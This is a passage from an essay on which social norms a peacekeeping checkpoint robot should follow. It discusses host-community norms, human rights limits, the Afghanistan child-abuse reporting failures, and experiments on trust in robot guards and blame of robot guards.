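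Coggins and Steinert call the first problem norm bias. They imagine a western European company that asks people in the service industry which norms a receptionist robot should follow. The robot then asks visitors to take off face coverings and offends Muslim women. The company had mistaken the norms of the people it asked for those of its visitors. This counts against the fourth premise, but even more against using designers' norms. It becomes a serious problem for host norms when designers consult one host community and then deploy the robot among two. A robot that had learned only from the farmers could treat the herders just as badly as the receptionist treated those women. The best reply is to record which group holds each norm and mark the other groups' views as unknown until someone asks them.

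Pluralistic ignorance is harder to deal with. It occurs when most people in a group privately dislike a norm but go along with it because they think everyone else supports it. Coggins and Steinert cite research on college students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking and wrongly believed they were unusual. Neither watching people nor asking them in public would reveal their private dislike, so designers could follow the IEEE procedure and still record a norm that hardly anybody wants. The robot would then make the problem worse by giving people more false evidence that the norm was popular each time it followed it.

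Interviewing people privately and asking them separately what they think and what they believe others think would help. But even if most farmers secretly find the greeting rule tiresome, the robot has a reason to follow it for now, because each farmer expects the others to be offended when the robot ignores it, and the old man will still be embarrassed in front of his neighbours. Learning that most farmers dislike the rule would weaken the claim that the community has chosen it, so the mission should then be readier to drop it if people ask.

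Norms also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, as handshakes did in much of Europe at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot that sees someone break a norm cannot tell whether that person is being rude or is among the first to abandon it. Updating quickly may lead the robot to copy rude behaviour, but updating slowly helps prolong a custom that people are abandoning. In Abyei, where women's share of participation in the peace conferences more than doubled in eighteen months, a list of norms from the start of that period could have misled a robot by the end. Openly updating the list solves most of this problem. A mission could also give every norm an expiry date, after which the robot stops relying on it until local people have confirmed it. That would take some time and money, but troops rotate anyway and each new battalion needs a briefing.

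The third premise also supports an objection about paternalism. If visitors have no standing to change local norms, it is unclear why they should have standing to choose which local norms the robot upholds. Coggins and Steinert give the example of a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, which forces its users to accept somebody else's view of swearing. The reply is that following a norm differs from enforcing it. The robot can greet the eldest person first without requiring anyone else to do so, and it need not scold a grandson who pushes in front. This distinction fails for norms about who may speak. If a robot follows the rule that men answer for their families, it has to ignore a woman who answers for herself, which enforces the rule against her.

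That woman's case is also the best illustration of the tyranny of the majority. If 51 per cent of a community want the robot to follow a norm and 49 per cent do not, a vote leaves nearly half of the community with a robot that behaves badly by their standards. Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem, since large majorities have supported very bad norms, including racial segregation in the United States. This is an objection to the third premise, which treats the community as one body with a right to govern itself. Donaldson and Dunfee's conditions of exit and voice give the minority some protection.

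A more practical reply is that many questions do not need a vote. The robot could ask a woman how she wants to be addressed, or let people choose between two lanes, though she may not feel free to choose the lane her relatives dislike. Letting people choose would not work for searches, because an armed group would soon learn to use the lane where people were searched least. Some majority norms are so oppressive that a robot should not follow them at all, which is a matter of human rights.

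The most fundamental trouble is robot-induced norm change. Coggins and Steinert argue that even a robot that follows every existing norm will create new ones, because people have to learn how to deal with it. They cite reports that regular users of voice assistants can start giving other people orders too, and a 2019 YouGov survey in which more than half of users said they were rude to their assistants. At the checkpoint, families that used to walk in a group might start walking in single file because the robot can only handle one person at a time, and within a year, perhaps, children would expect to do this. The claim that visitors have no standing to change norms therefore seems to imply that they have none to bring the robot.

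The usual reply is that any settings would cause some change and that local ones would probably cause the least. This helps in choosing between settings but not in deciding whether to deploy the robot, because not deploying it would change nothing. A force that takes the third premise seriously should therefore ask host communities whether they want the robot at all, as well as how it should behave, and be ready to withdraw it if people dislike how it affects them.

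The seventh trouble, which Coggins and Steinert call paths of least resistance, concerns the second premise. People often keep following a norm out of habit after they have decided that it is wrong. In their example, staff at a company committed to equality still recommend a masculine voice for the robot that gives orders and a feminine one for the robot that helps. Following the norm then does harm too, so a mission cannot assume that following local manners is harmless. Coggins and Steinert accept that departing from the norm also has drawbacks, because people may resent a robot that reminds them of their principles. The best reply is to let the community say whether it wants the robot to follow its habits or its principles. A robot that speaks to women directly is following the community's declared norms if the town council and the women's association have both said that women should answer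 for themselves, but not if only the mission's gender adviser has said so.

### A default that reasons can defeat

None of the seven troubles is a reason to prefer the designers' norms or the soldiers' drill. Bias, paternalism and outdated norms would be at least as bad in a robot that followed foreign rules, and fewer of the people it stopped would be able to correct it. Coggins and Steinert do not want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. But the troubles show that the original conclusion is too strong, because a robot should not always follow a norm just because the community has it.

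The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that the robot should follow the host community's norms by default and anyone who wants it to depart from them has to give a good reason. Donaldson (1996), in *Values in Tension*, took a similar position on managers working abroad, somewhere between always following local norms and applying home standards everywhere.

A robot should depart from the host community's norms only for reasons that concern the people at the checkpoint, such as a specific danger, a violation of someone's rights, or evidence that the community no longer wants the norm. A difference in the drill or the manufacturer's charge for a new setting should not count as a reason. Where two host communities disagree, there may be no single default, and the robot should as far as possible treat each person by the norms of their own community.

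The default could also become an excuse. Wempe observes that norms in a company's home country are usually stricter than those in the host country. British American Tobacco, for example, had a restrictive policy on underage smoking in its Western markets but did not carry it through in Kenya. A force might similarly let its robot search people roughly on the grounds that the local police do. Hypernorms were supposed to prevent this, but Mayer and Cava (1995), in *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination*, found none in Donaldson and Dunfee's writings up to then that would rule out even blatant sex discrimination where the host country tolerates it. According to Wempe, Donaldson and Dunfee's 1999 book did identify one on gender discrimination, but only as a presumption that counter-evidence can rebut. The default therefore needs a firmer limit than their theory provides.

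The argument already gives usable answers in the easier cases. Greeting the eldest first delays the traders by a few seconds, which is not a good enough reason to stop doing it. The soldiers have a reason to search a woman's bag but no reason to do it in front of men, so they can put up a screen and have a female soldier watch the video. The herders' knives are the hardest of the three cases. If someone has recently attacked people with a knife on that road, the robot may ask the herders to hand theirs over, as long as it tells them why and they get the knives back on the other side.

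## When a local norm conflicts with human rights

The usual proposal for a firmer limit on the default is the human rights constraint, under which a machine may follow local norms only where they do not violate human rights. The IEEE committee also supported this constraint. A moral relativist would reject it because they regard human rights as the local norms of another culture.

### Why relativism does not forbid interference

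Relativists argue that outsiders must not interfere, because societies disagree about right and wrong and no higher standard exists to judge between them. On this view, the robot at the checkpoint would do whatever local people expected, and the soldiers would not voice their opinions.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Interlude*, a chapter of a 1972 book on ethics, argued that the conclusion does not follow. He divided popular relativism into three propositions: "right" can only mean "right for a given society"; what is right for a society is what helps it to function; and it is therefore wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. The third proposition contradicts the first because it is a universal rule, meant to bind even visitors whose own society approves of interfering. If the soldiers come from a country where people believe that a soldier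 must stop a beating wherever he sees one, then on the relativist's own account stopping it is right for them, and the relativist has no grounds for objecting.

Williams also found the phrase "a society" ambiguous. A society defined by its values trivially cannot survive a change in them, while one defined as some people and their descendants can survive almost any change. He thought there were facts to discover between these extremes, for instance that a practice supports far more of a community's life than a visitor can see, and that people would be lost without it. Those running a mission should want to know this before they disturb anything. But Williams insisted that such findings "cannot take over the work of deciding what to do".

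A relativist may reply that the visitors had no right to be there in the first place. Williams considered this reply in the case of Cortés's soldiers, who were horrified by the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed people. He compared them to a burglar who comes across the owner of the house trying to murder somebody. The burglar is trespassing, but that does not oblige him to stand by. (Nor does stopping the murder entitle him to stay in the house, which a mission should bear in mind.)

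### A stronger relativism

A more careful relativist can drop the universal ban. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, defines relativism as the view that there are many equally true moral codes, as opposed to one true code or none. This view does not directly imply anything about tolerance. But if it is true, soldiers who override a farmer's norm may be unable to give him a reason he would have to accept, even if he reasoned well from his own code, in which case they would be relying on force. Most peacekeepers come from places where people disapprove of coercing others without a justification those others could accept, so their own code gives them a reason to hold back.

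History strengthens the case. Williams himself accepted that many people have interfered with other societies without understanding them, and that their interference was often more brutal than what they were trying to stop.

This version is consistent and is a good argument for restraint, but it does not justify siding with whoever speaks for the community. A man who forces his sister to stay at home may also have no reason to give her that she would have to accept. If coercion needs a justification that the coerced person could accept, he owes her one just as anyone who coerces him owes him one.

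### Whether human rights belong to one culture

The human rights constraint faces a more specific objection, which is that these rights are themselves the product of one culture. In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it received the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). The anthropologists asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings and not merely state the values of Western Europe and America. They proposed three principles:

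1. Individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences.
2. No one has discovered a technique for ranking cultures by quality.
3. Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code is to that extent less applicable to everyone else.

The second principle is weaker than it looks because people can judge a single practice without ranking whole cultures, which nobody can do. Members of a culture judge their own practices all the time. The first principle is more relevant to the checkpoint. The statement warned that people cannot develop fully while "men who have the power to enforce their commands" tell them that their way of life is inferior. A robot with riflemen behind it could easily give them that impression.

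The anthropologists also made an exception for governments that deny their citizens a say or try to conquer weaker peoples. They suggested restraining such a government by appealing to its people's "underlying cultural values." Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) objects that if outsiders may use their own values to decide whether to call on Germans to reject Nazism, it is unclear why they may not act on those values more directly.

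Half a century later, the Kenyan-born legal scholar Makau Mutua revived the objection in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001). He argued that the human rights movement tells a story with three roles. The savage is officially a state but really a culture, the victim is helpless and innocent, and the saviour is the UN, a Western government or a charity. He considered human rights law well-meaning but "fundamentally Eurocentric", and thought it continued a colonial habit of ranking peoples. American University's *Rethinking Human Rights Politics* (2025) gives the example of American leaders who used the plight of Afghan women to justify their policies.

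A robot that arrives with foreign soldiers to free local women from their customs would closely match the saviour in Mutua's story. He also gives a practical reason to avoid that role, which is that people who resent the saviour may protect the offender. He thinks Serbs may have sympathised with Slobodan Milošević partly because they felt the West had stigmatised him.

Mutua is not a relativist, though. He says that the bias in the rhetoric doesn't affect whether a particular judgment is correct, so a man may be a war criminal even if the foreigners who call him one are arrogant. He traces the drive for universal rights to the people who fought slavery and colonial rule, whom the official history tends to leave out, and he calls for a truly universal and multicultural human rights law.

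One reply to the objection is that an idea's origin does not determine who may use it. The numerals on the traders' price tags came from India, yet everyone in the market uses them. This shows that a right of Western origin *could* be valid for everyone, but not that any particular right is.

The American Anthropological Association also changed its position. In 1999 its members voted to adopt the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*, which takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline and also relies on later treaties, including the convention on discrimination against women. The Association accepted a duty to "protest and oppose" when any society denies its own members or others the opportunity to realise their humanity. Under the declaration, people may live by their culture and change it, as long as they do not reduce others' capacity to do the same.

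The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* keeps that commitment but adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of rights on another. It also says that Melville Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, although it appeared under the executive board's name. The disagreement has therefore moved from whether universal rights exist to who may interpret them. The mission must also specify who may do so, because an instruction to "respect human rights" does not specify how long a robot may keep somebody waiting.

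Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese scholar of Islamic law, offers the most constructive reply. *Abdullahi An-Na'im's Philosophy on Islam and Human Rights* (Baderin, 2010) summarises the position he developed over two decades. He argues that human rights ought by definition to be universal, but that they cannot be applied everywhere without substantial agreement on what they are. That agreement has to come from argument within each culture as well as between cultures. An-Na'im finds authority for both liberal and conservative views in the Qur'an and the example of the Prophet, so which view prevails depends on the choices Muslims make. He thinks reforms from outside the tradition would lack legitimacy and probably fail.

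An-Na'im does not ask outsiders to accept whatever a tradition currently requires. Sudan executed his teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, for alleged apostasy, and An-Na'im has written that he would rather live in a secularised Sudan than under a totalitarian version of Islamic law. Other African scholars have also looked for support for human rights in their own traditions. Francis Deng, who contributed to Brookings' *Human Rights in Africa*, has argued that the traditional values of the Dinka, one of the peoples at the checkpoints in Abyei, are basically compatible with human rights.

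Agreement of this kind takes decades, which is too long for a woman who needs an answer on her way to market this morning. Still, a mission can use An-Na'im's approach before it deploys the robot. For each right that it expects to cause trouble, it can find out whether the host state's constitution or treaties recognise the right and which local people already defend it. If some do, the robot is taking a side in a local argument rather than bringing in a foreign rule, though this is still delicate.

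### Following, enforcing and staying out

A robot can respect a local norm by following it, by enforcing it on other people, or by leaving people to deal with it among themselves. Much of the apparent conflict between local norms and human rights comes from treating these as the same thing. Williams made a similar distinction when he called "when in Rome do as the Romans do" a principle of etiquette at best, and added that the difficulty lies in *putting up with* what the Romans do.

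Enforcing a norm needs much more justification than following one. Following a norm mostly just inconveniences the visitor, and the constraint forbids it only where the robot's own act would violate somebody's rights. But enforcement can restrict what other people do. A grandmother who disapproves of a young woman's behaviour can scold her, while a robot at a barrier, backed by soldiers, can stop her from travelling. The robot should therefore never enforce a norm that violates rights, and it needs a specific reason, such as a danger on the road, to enforce even a harmless one.

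Staying out is usually right for a visitor, but it is not neutral when the visitor already contributes to what is happening, for instance by controlling the road or paying one of the people involved.

### Women searched only by women

Suppose the farmers expect only women to search women. The mission can follow this norm without violating anyone's rights. The norm also protects privacy and dignity, as human rights law does, so a relativist, a human rights lawyer and a farmer could all agree on it.

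When no female soldier is on duty to search them, women have to wait while men walk through, so a norm meant to protect women puts them at a disadvantage. The mission, not the farmers, caused this inequality by sending too few women. It should either send more or train local women to do the searches.

Some women will not care who searches them. A trader with a cart of tomatoes may prefer being searched by a male soldier now to waiting until ten o'clock for a female soldier. The mission can follow the norm without forcing it on her, so the robot could offer her the choice. It would have to ask her out of her relatives' hearing. The mission might still forbid its men to search women, to protect both sides from accusations. That would be a sensible rule, but it would be the mission's rule, so officers should not tell the trader that her customs require it.

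### A woman travelling alone

In the other case, a woman comes to the barrier alone. A man behind her tells the robot that women here do not travel without a male relative and that it must send her back. He may be right about the norm, but he is asking the robot to enforce it against her rather than to follow a norm in its own behavior.

The robot should refuse. The Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to move freely within a country. The 1999 anthropologists' test leads to the same conclusion, because the man would be following his culture in a way that reduces her ability to live her life. The robot should search her as it would anyone else and lift the barrier.

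This imposes foreign norms on the man only in a limited sense. He can still believe that women should not travel alone, argue with her, and refuse to travel that way himself, but he does not get the help of an armed foreign force. He would have a stronger objection if men from the town used to stop women on this road themselves and no longer dare to because of the soldiers. In that case the checkpoint has already changed how the norm works, and the mission cannot claim to be staying out, because it must either protect her passage or block it.

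The robot also should not stop and wait for an officer whenever someone objects, because any man on the road could then delay any woman by complaining.

Letting her through may also put her in danger. The robot should not announce her destination or tell the man later when she came back. An officer could ask her privately whether she wants help. There is good reason to ask a ten-year-old traveller where their family is, whether the child is a girl or a boy.

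The case is harder if the man is a police officer and the rule is a law. Rule 2 of the UN's Ten Rules, on respect for the host country's law, then conflicts with rule 5, on human rights. The mission cannot repeal the law, but it can refuse to let its robot enforce it, and it should get the host state to agree to this before putting up a barrier. If the police then set up their own checkpoint fifty metres further on, the mission could protest and warn travellers, but that would not solve the woman's problem.

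Human rights law limits how much force anyone may use. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, points out that this law applies in both peace and war. It therefore covers the checkpoint whether or not the Fourth Geneva Convention does. In law enforcement, force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. UN principles from 1990 allow officers to use firearms only against grave threats, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A woman does not pose such a threat merely by walking on after the robot has told her to stop, even if a local norm forbids her to be there.

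Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, argues that such weapons could not meet these conditions. It says they would miss cues such as tone of voice, could not calm a frightened person, and might mistake fear of the machine for hostility. They could also discriminate because of their developers' biases, and they would reduce people to data points, which it regards as a violation of dignity. It predicts that machines will probably never read people as well as people do. Progress in AI could prove this wrong, but the argument from dignity does not depend on that prediction. These objections apply to the unarmed checkpoint robot mainly through what the robot reports to the soldiers.

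### What American troops in Afghanistan were told to overlook

Not intervening went badly wrong in Afghanistan. In September 2015 the *New York Times* reported that American soldiers had been told to ignore the sexual abuse of boys by allied Afghan commanders. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon's inspector general and SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction spending, to investigate.

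The DoD Inspector General's *Implementation of the DoD Leahy Law Regarding Allegations of Child Sexual Abuse* (2017) found no official guidance that discouraged troops from reporting abuse. However, some service members told investigators that they, or people they knew, had heard informally that nothing could be done because Afghanistan was a sovereign country, the matter was not a priority for the command, or the local police should handle it. One described the attitude as "Afghan problem, Afghan solution". None of these service members had witnessed abuse.

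SIGAR's *Child Sexual Assault in Afghanistan* (2017), released in January 2018, found no evidence that US forces had been told to ignore abuse. SIGAR interviewed 16 current and former service members. One said that he and his colleagues saw inappropriate behaviour involving Afghan forces and children and thought it best to "leave it alone". Another, according to Air Force Times' *US troops did not have proper training on how to report* (2018), recalled something that seemed at the time to be "an odd culture thing".

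The findings of the two investigations are compatible if there was no general order but plenty of informal discouragement. Training probably contributed to that discouragement. The inspector general found that Navy and Marine Corps cultural courses briefly presented paedophilia as a cultural norm in Afghanistan. The Marine Corps guide contained advice to accept the culture "without making judgments", and to expect jokes on the subject and "move on", but no instructions on what to do about actual abuse. In September 2015, after the press reports, commanders gave the first explicit order to report child sexual abuse.

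Some soldiers did intervene. Air Force Times' *DOD IG* (2017) describes two who struck an Afghan police officer in 2011 after he allegedly confessed to raping a boy. The army relieved them of their duties on that deployment.

It was wrong to call the abuse a local norm. The inspector general concluded that it violated Afghan and international law. Article 427 of the Afghan penal code punished "pederasty" with long imprisonment. President Ashraf Ghani said in September 2015 that Afghan law, culture and religious values all treated the sexual abuse of children as one of the severest crimes. Ghani had a foreign audience to consider by then, but others had condemned such abuse earlier. The Taliban had banned *bacha bazi*, in which men keep boys as dancers and often abuse them, but the practice revived after 2001, according to The Independent. Afghanistan's own human rights commission described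 it in 2014 as a kind of trafficking.

Some evidence supports the other side. The commission called the practice a long-standing custom, and a research team attached to the US military described relationships between boys and older men as an openly celebrated tradition. Enforcement was also weak. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan's Child Sexual Abuse Complicity Problem* (2017) noted that the government had still not kept its promise to make *bacha bazi* a specific crime. Neither investigation included a survey of what ordinary Afghans thought.

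But a practice can be old and common without being a norm in Malle's sense, which requires people to demand it of each other. The men who kept boys were typically wealthy or powerful, including commanders and police, and the boys mostly came from poor families or had no guardians. The US State Department reported a taboo against speaking about the abuse, which suggests shame or fear more than approval. When three Afghan soldiers caught two sergeants trying to assault a girl in 2015, the soldiers reported them at once, and an Afghan court sentenced both sergeants to six years. So the supposed norm was mostly what powerful men could get away with. Even if most adults had approved, the boys would still have had their rights, and they were part of the community too.

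The 2002 agreement between the international force and the Afghan authorities required foreign troops to respect Afghanistan's laws and culture. Afghan law forbade the abuse, so the agreement gave soldiers a reason to report it. The inspector general concluded that US troops could use reasonable force to stop abuse they observed, although they were not obliged to.

The United States was also involved, because it trained and paid the Afghan forces. The Leahy laws bar American aid to foreign units when there is credible information that they have committed gross violations of human rights. SIGAR found that the Pentagon had used an exemption to keep funding 12 Afghan units implicated in 14 such incidents in 2013. None of those incidents involved child sexual assault. The full extent of the child sexual abuse is unknown. The Pentagon was tracking 16 allegations from 2010 to 2016, while military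 records from 2005 to 2015 contained more than 300 entries, many of them duplicates.

A robot could repeat the Marine guide's mistake on a larger scale. If an engineer labels a pattern of behaviour "local custom, ignore", every robot with that software will ignore it, and none will report it out of unease, as a person might to a chaplain or a journalist. Anyone applying this label should first find out who benefits from the practice, who is harmed by it, and whether local law already forbids it. Possible abuse of a child should never be labelled this way. The robot should send what it recorded to a named officer and to someone outside the unit that works with the suspect. A person must then judge the report, because a false one could ruin an innocent man and a careless one could expose the boy.

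## Do people hold robot peacekeepers to the same norms as human ones?

The answers so far mostly assume that a robot should behave as a considerate human visitor would, but the IEEE committee pointed out that people may have different norms for machines. The old man who heads a farming family might find a greeting from a machine ridiculous, or suspect that the soldiers sent it because they couldn't be bothered to greet him themselves. In that case, a robot that copied local manners exactly would still offend him.

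Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to show people a soldier and a robot doing the same things at a checkpoint and compare their judgements. Ideally, the participants would come from places where peacekeepers work. Several teams have run parts of this experiment.

### An armed robot in a virtual market

The research with the most realistic setting came from James Bliss, a psychologist at Old Dominion University in Virginia. The US Air Force gave him nearly $800,000 to study how civilians react to robots in authority (Cawley, 2018, *ODU Researcher Explores our Trust of Robots*). *Robot Peacekeepers* (Bliss, Gao and colleagues, 2019) summarises the three years of experiments that followed.

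Participants entered a virtual market on a computer and bought something from each of 18 vendors in a set order. While they shopped, a robot with a non-lethal weapon approached them and demanded that they hand over a personal item. They decided whether to comply, answered a short questionnaire about how much they trusted the robot, and went on shopping. The researchers also recorded how often people complied, how long they took to decide, and whether they bought the right goods.

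| Year | Participants | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153, in the US, China, Japan and Israel | The robot's words: whether they stressed emotion, behaviour or reasoning, and whether the appeal was analytic or comparative |
| 2 | 140, in the US, China and Japan | The robot's patrol orders (offensive or defensive), and whether it had a lethal weapon as backup |
| 3 | 140, in the US, China and Japan | The robot's looks (human-like, machine-like or a mixture), and its non-lethal weapon (taser or pepper spray) |

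Each participant met every version of the robot that the team was testing that year. The team also compared "native" participants, who lived in their own country, with "expatriates", who lived in one of the others. This design can help separate the effects of where people come from and where they live. For example, if Americans in China react more like Americans at home than like their Chinese neighbours, upbringing probably matters more than surroundings. Cawley counts seven groups of 20 people each, although three nationalities in three countries would make nine.

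Americans and Chinese generally complied most often. In the first two years, but not the third, compliance also seemed to be related to people's general level of trust, which a questionnaire had measured beforehand.

Most people took longer to decide when the robot had lethal backup, was on offensive patrol, carried pepper spray, looked like a machine, or used emotional or analytic appeals. They trusted the robot more when it carried pepper spray or used those appeals, so a slow decision did not always mean distrust. They also trusted human-like robots more than machine-like ones.

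Americans tended to trust the robots more than other participants did, wherever they lived. *Trust of Simulated Robotic Peacekeepers among Resident and Expatriate Americans* reports that Americans living in Japan trusted the robots most, followed by those at home and then those in China. It suggests that people who choose to live abroad may have a particular attitude to trust. That might explain the higher trust among Americans in Japan, but those in China had also moved abroad and trusted the robots less than Americans at home did. People may instead pick up attitudes from the country they live in, or different kinds of Americans may move to Japan and China, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

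None of the rankings is very secure. Each group had about 20 people, so a few unusually obedient or stubborn participants could change its rank. The team recruited many participants by referral, through college classes, language schools and government laboratories, and tested some in cafes and churches. In 2018 Bliss told Cawley that the Japanese seemed more likely to comply with the robot, and he thought their country's experience with robots might be the reason. In the summary published a year later, the Americans and the Chinese rank first. Either the full analysis did not support his early impression, or the impression was true of only one year.

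The participants were also in no danger. They said they took the task seriously, but nobody lost a real possession or faced a real weapon. The team has since begun to repeat the third year's experiment with a virtual reality headset, which should make the robot more vivid without making it dangerous. None of the participants came from the kind of country where most missions work, either. An American student who has never met an armed patrol may react quite differently from a herder who has met dozens and been robbed by some of them.

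The experiments show that people from different places react differently to an armed robot. Their main limitation here is that every peacekeeper in the market was a robot, so they can't show whether people hold robots to the same norms as humans. The Americans in China trusted the robot less than other Americans did, but they might have trusted a human soldier less too.

### Compliance, trust and acceptance

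At the checkpoint, a herder *complies* when he hands over his knife. He *trusts* the robot if he is willing to depend on it because he believes it will protect him, or at least not harm him. He *accepts* it if he thinks it should be there and has some right to ask for the knife. He may do any one of these without the others. He might hand over the knife only because of the riflemen, or trust the robot to return it but still think foreigners have no right to take it.

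Most people took longer to decide when the robot could call on a lethal weapon. Perhaps they did not want to comply and were weighing up what would happen if they refused. This seems more likely than the alternative, that they were working out whether a better-armed robot had more right to their belongings. The researchers would have recorded compliance in either case if people handed the item over, so compliance alone does not show that people accepted the robot's right to take it.

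Bliss and colleagues found that people's compliance and their stated trust tended to go together in all three years. Compliance is therefore some evidence of trust when refusing has no consequences, as in a simulation. On a real road, frightened people comply whether or not they trust the robot, so compliance could easily fail to match stated trust.

People will obey even an unarmed robot. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* reports an experiment in which either a human or a robot gave participants instructions, and the robot could pressure people into continuing a very tedious task. Continuing a boring task out of awkwardness is very different from accepting the robot's authority. The result suggests that people at a checkpoint might also obey a wrong or foolish instruction, such as an order to wait in the sun for an hour because the software has crashed.

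Trusting a security robot also differs from accepting its use, since some traits predict only one of the two. *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust* describes a study in which people watched a video of a security robot using a non-lethal weapon on one of three actors. The researchers asked viewers how much they trusted the robot and, separately, how much they wanted armies or public authorities to use such robots. Agreeableness and high expectations of automation were related to both answers. The belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all was related only to trust, and intellect, a personality trait, was related only to wanting the robots in use.

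Who appears to be in charge may matter as well. Two researchers at the University of Toronto tested 32 people with Pepper, a small humanoid robot. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that people were more likely to trust the robot's help when the researchers presented it as an assistant to a human authority than as the authority itself. If this also holds for guards, the checkpoint robot should say that it works for a named officer and point out where he is standing. However, Pepper was offering help in a laboratory, and at a checkpoint, hearing the officer's name may make things worse for someone who fears him.

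*Robot Peacekeepers* concludes that a robot's words, duties and human-like looks could all help get people to comply, and that such robots might become a cost-effective option for American peacekeeping abroad. Compliance is an odd target to design for, because a mission could also increase it by bringing more rifles. Besides counting how many people stop at the barrier, a mission should count how many take another road, complain, or say in private that they would rather deal with a soldier.

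### Polite guards and rude guards

*Politeness Counts* (Inbar and Meyer, 2019) compared robot guards with human ones. The researchers work at Tel Aviv University, but all of their participants were in the United States. Participants went online to look at scenes in which a guard at the entrance to an office building dealt with a young or old man or woman, and they rated the guard from 1 to 5.

The first experiment, with 99 participants, used only a robot guard, a muscular metal humanoid. Participants rated it 3.52 for friendliness when it was polite and 1.66 when it was rude. Rudeness also raised its rating for being intimidating from 3.31 to 4.27 and lowered its rating for fairness from 3.20 to 2.41. These are large effects. Politeness accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in friendliness ratings that remained after setting aside the other factors in the analysis.

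In the second experiment, 118 people rated how polite various requests were, without seeing any guard. Inbar and Meyer then chose four of the requests for the third experiment, in which 101 people saw either a robot or a human guard make them.

| The guard's words | Politeness of the words (experiment 2) | Fairness of the guard (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 4.62 | 3.80 |
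| "Stop. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" | 2.52 | 2.74 |
| "Hello. Give me your bag for inspection." | 2.16 | 3.05 |
| "Stop! Give me your bag for inspection." | 1.17 | 2.07 |

The two middle rows are in an unexpected order. People thought "Stop" followed by a courteous question was slightly more polite than "Hello" followed by an order, but they rated the guard who said "Hello" as slightly fairer. The gap is small and different people gave the two sets of ratings, so it may mean nothing. If it is real, American onlookers care more about whether a guard greets people than about how he phrases the demand, and the farmers' insistence on a proper greeting would seem less strange to the soldiers.

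In the fourth experiment, 213 people watched 12-second animations instead of seeing pictures. They also rated how appropriate the guard's behaviour was, giving the polite guard 4.25 and the rude one 2.11. In both the third and fourth experiments, Inbar and Meyer found no significant difference between judgements of the robot and of the human, so participants seemed to want the same manners from both.

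The American participants also judged a guard who was rude to an old woman no more harshly than one who was rude to a young man, which surprised Inbar and Meyer. Perhaps rudeness made such a strong impression that nothing else mattered, although the effect persisted with the milder wordings. A robot in the market town should be polite to everybody but also consider age and sex, because the farmers have a rule about elders that Americans looking at an office building do not share. Every scene also showed one person at a time, so no guard had to choose whom to greet first.

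Fairness usually means treating like cases alike, but these participants mostly rated a guard as fair if it was polite. This is a concern for a mission that is supposed to be impartial. A robot that searched every herder and waved every farmer through might seem perfectly fair to bystanders if it said "Hello" and "Would you mind" to the herders, though the herders would probably notice the unequal treatment sooner.

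Nobody in these experiments had their own bag searched, and the guard's words appeared only as text. Inbar and Meyer expect politeness to matter even more in real encounters, where a confrontation is possible. That is plausible, but people with a rifle pointed at them may also be too afraid to care much about politeness. An earlier classroom version with 30 people in Israel, in Hebrew, gave similar results. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* extends the finding beyond pictures and humanoids with eight studies of a robot arm and a mobile robot, some on video and some live. Polite behaviour again improved what people thought of the interaction. But those robots were helping to set a table, and rudeness is easier to put up with in that setting than from a guard.

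### Blame for standing by

People expect a peacekeeper to have good manners and to do the right thing when something goes badly wrong. In the second case, they do seem to treat robots differently from humans.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, asked people in Japan and the United States about a hypothetical mining accident in which a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, can save them only by doing something that will kill a fifth. Participants first said whether it would be morally permissible to intervene. They then learned what the repairman or robot had done, and marked on a slider how much blame he or it deserved.

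The order of the questions separates norms from blame. People can state a norm before anything has happened, but blame comes afterwards and also depends on what the person being blamed knew, what they intended and whether they had a good reason. Komatsu and colleagues expected norms to vary more between cultures than blame, since people everywhere work out other people's intentions in similar ways.

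In their second experiment, which ran in both countries, the only way to stop the train was to open a chute and drop a worker to his death. Of the Japanese participants, 50.6 per cent thought it permissible for the robot to do this, and 39.7 per cent thought so for the human. Among the Americans, the figures were 54.8 per cent for the robot and 56.8 per cent for the human. The Americans therefore applied practically the same norm to both, while the Japanese were somewhat more willing to let the robot act.

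People blamed the robot and the repairman about equally for opening the chute (42.4 and 41.2 points), but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing (23.7 points against 14.3). The pattern did not differ significantly between the two countries. The gap for inaction was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. It was larger in the Japanese sample than in the American one, where it was not significant by itself, but Scheutz and Malle had found the same pattern across earlier American studies with over 3,000 participants. A first experiment, with only Japanese participants and a switch instead of a chute, gave a similar result.

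People may forgive the repairman because they can imagine being him, frozen with his hand on the lever. They may find it harder to imagine why a robot would hesitate. If so, a robot that explained its decision might get some of the same sympathy, and Komatsu and colleagues suggest testing this.

These results are a problem for the cautious robot described in earlier sections, which stays out of local quarrels and does nothing when no action is permissible. Suppose two men start fighting beside the barrier and neither the robot nor the nearest soldier steps in. If the results apply here, people may blame the robot more, even if they would have expected the same of both. The comparison is weak, because the mine scenario was a choice between one death and four and involved no foreigners. Still, a mission should not assume that townspeople will see a passive robot as neutral.

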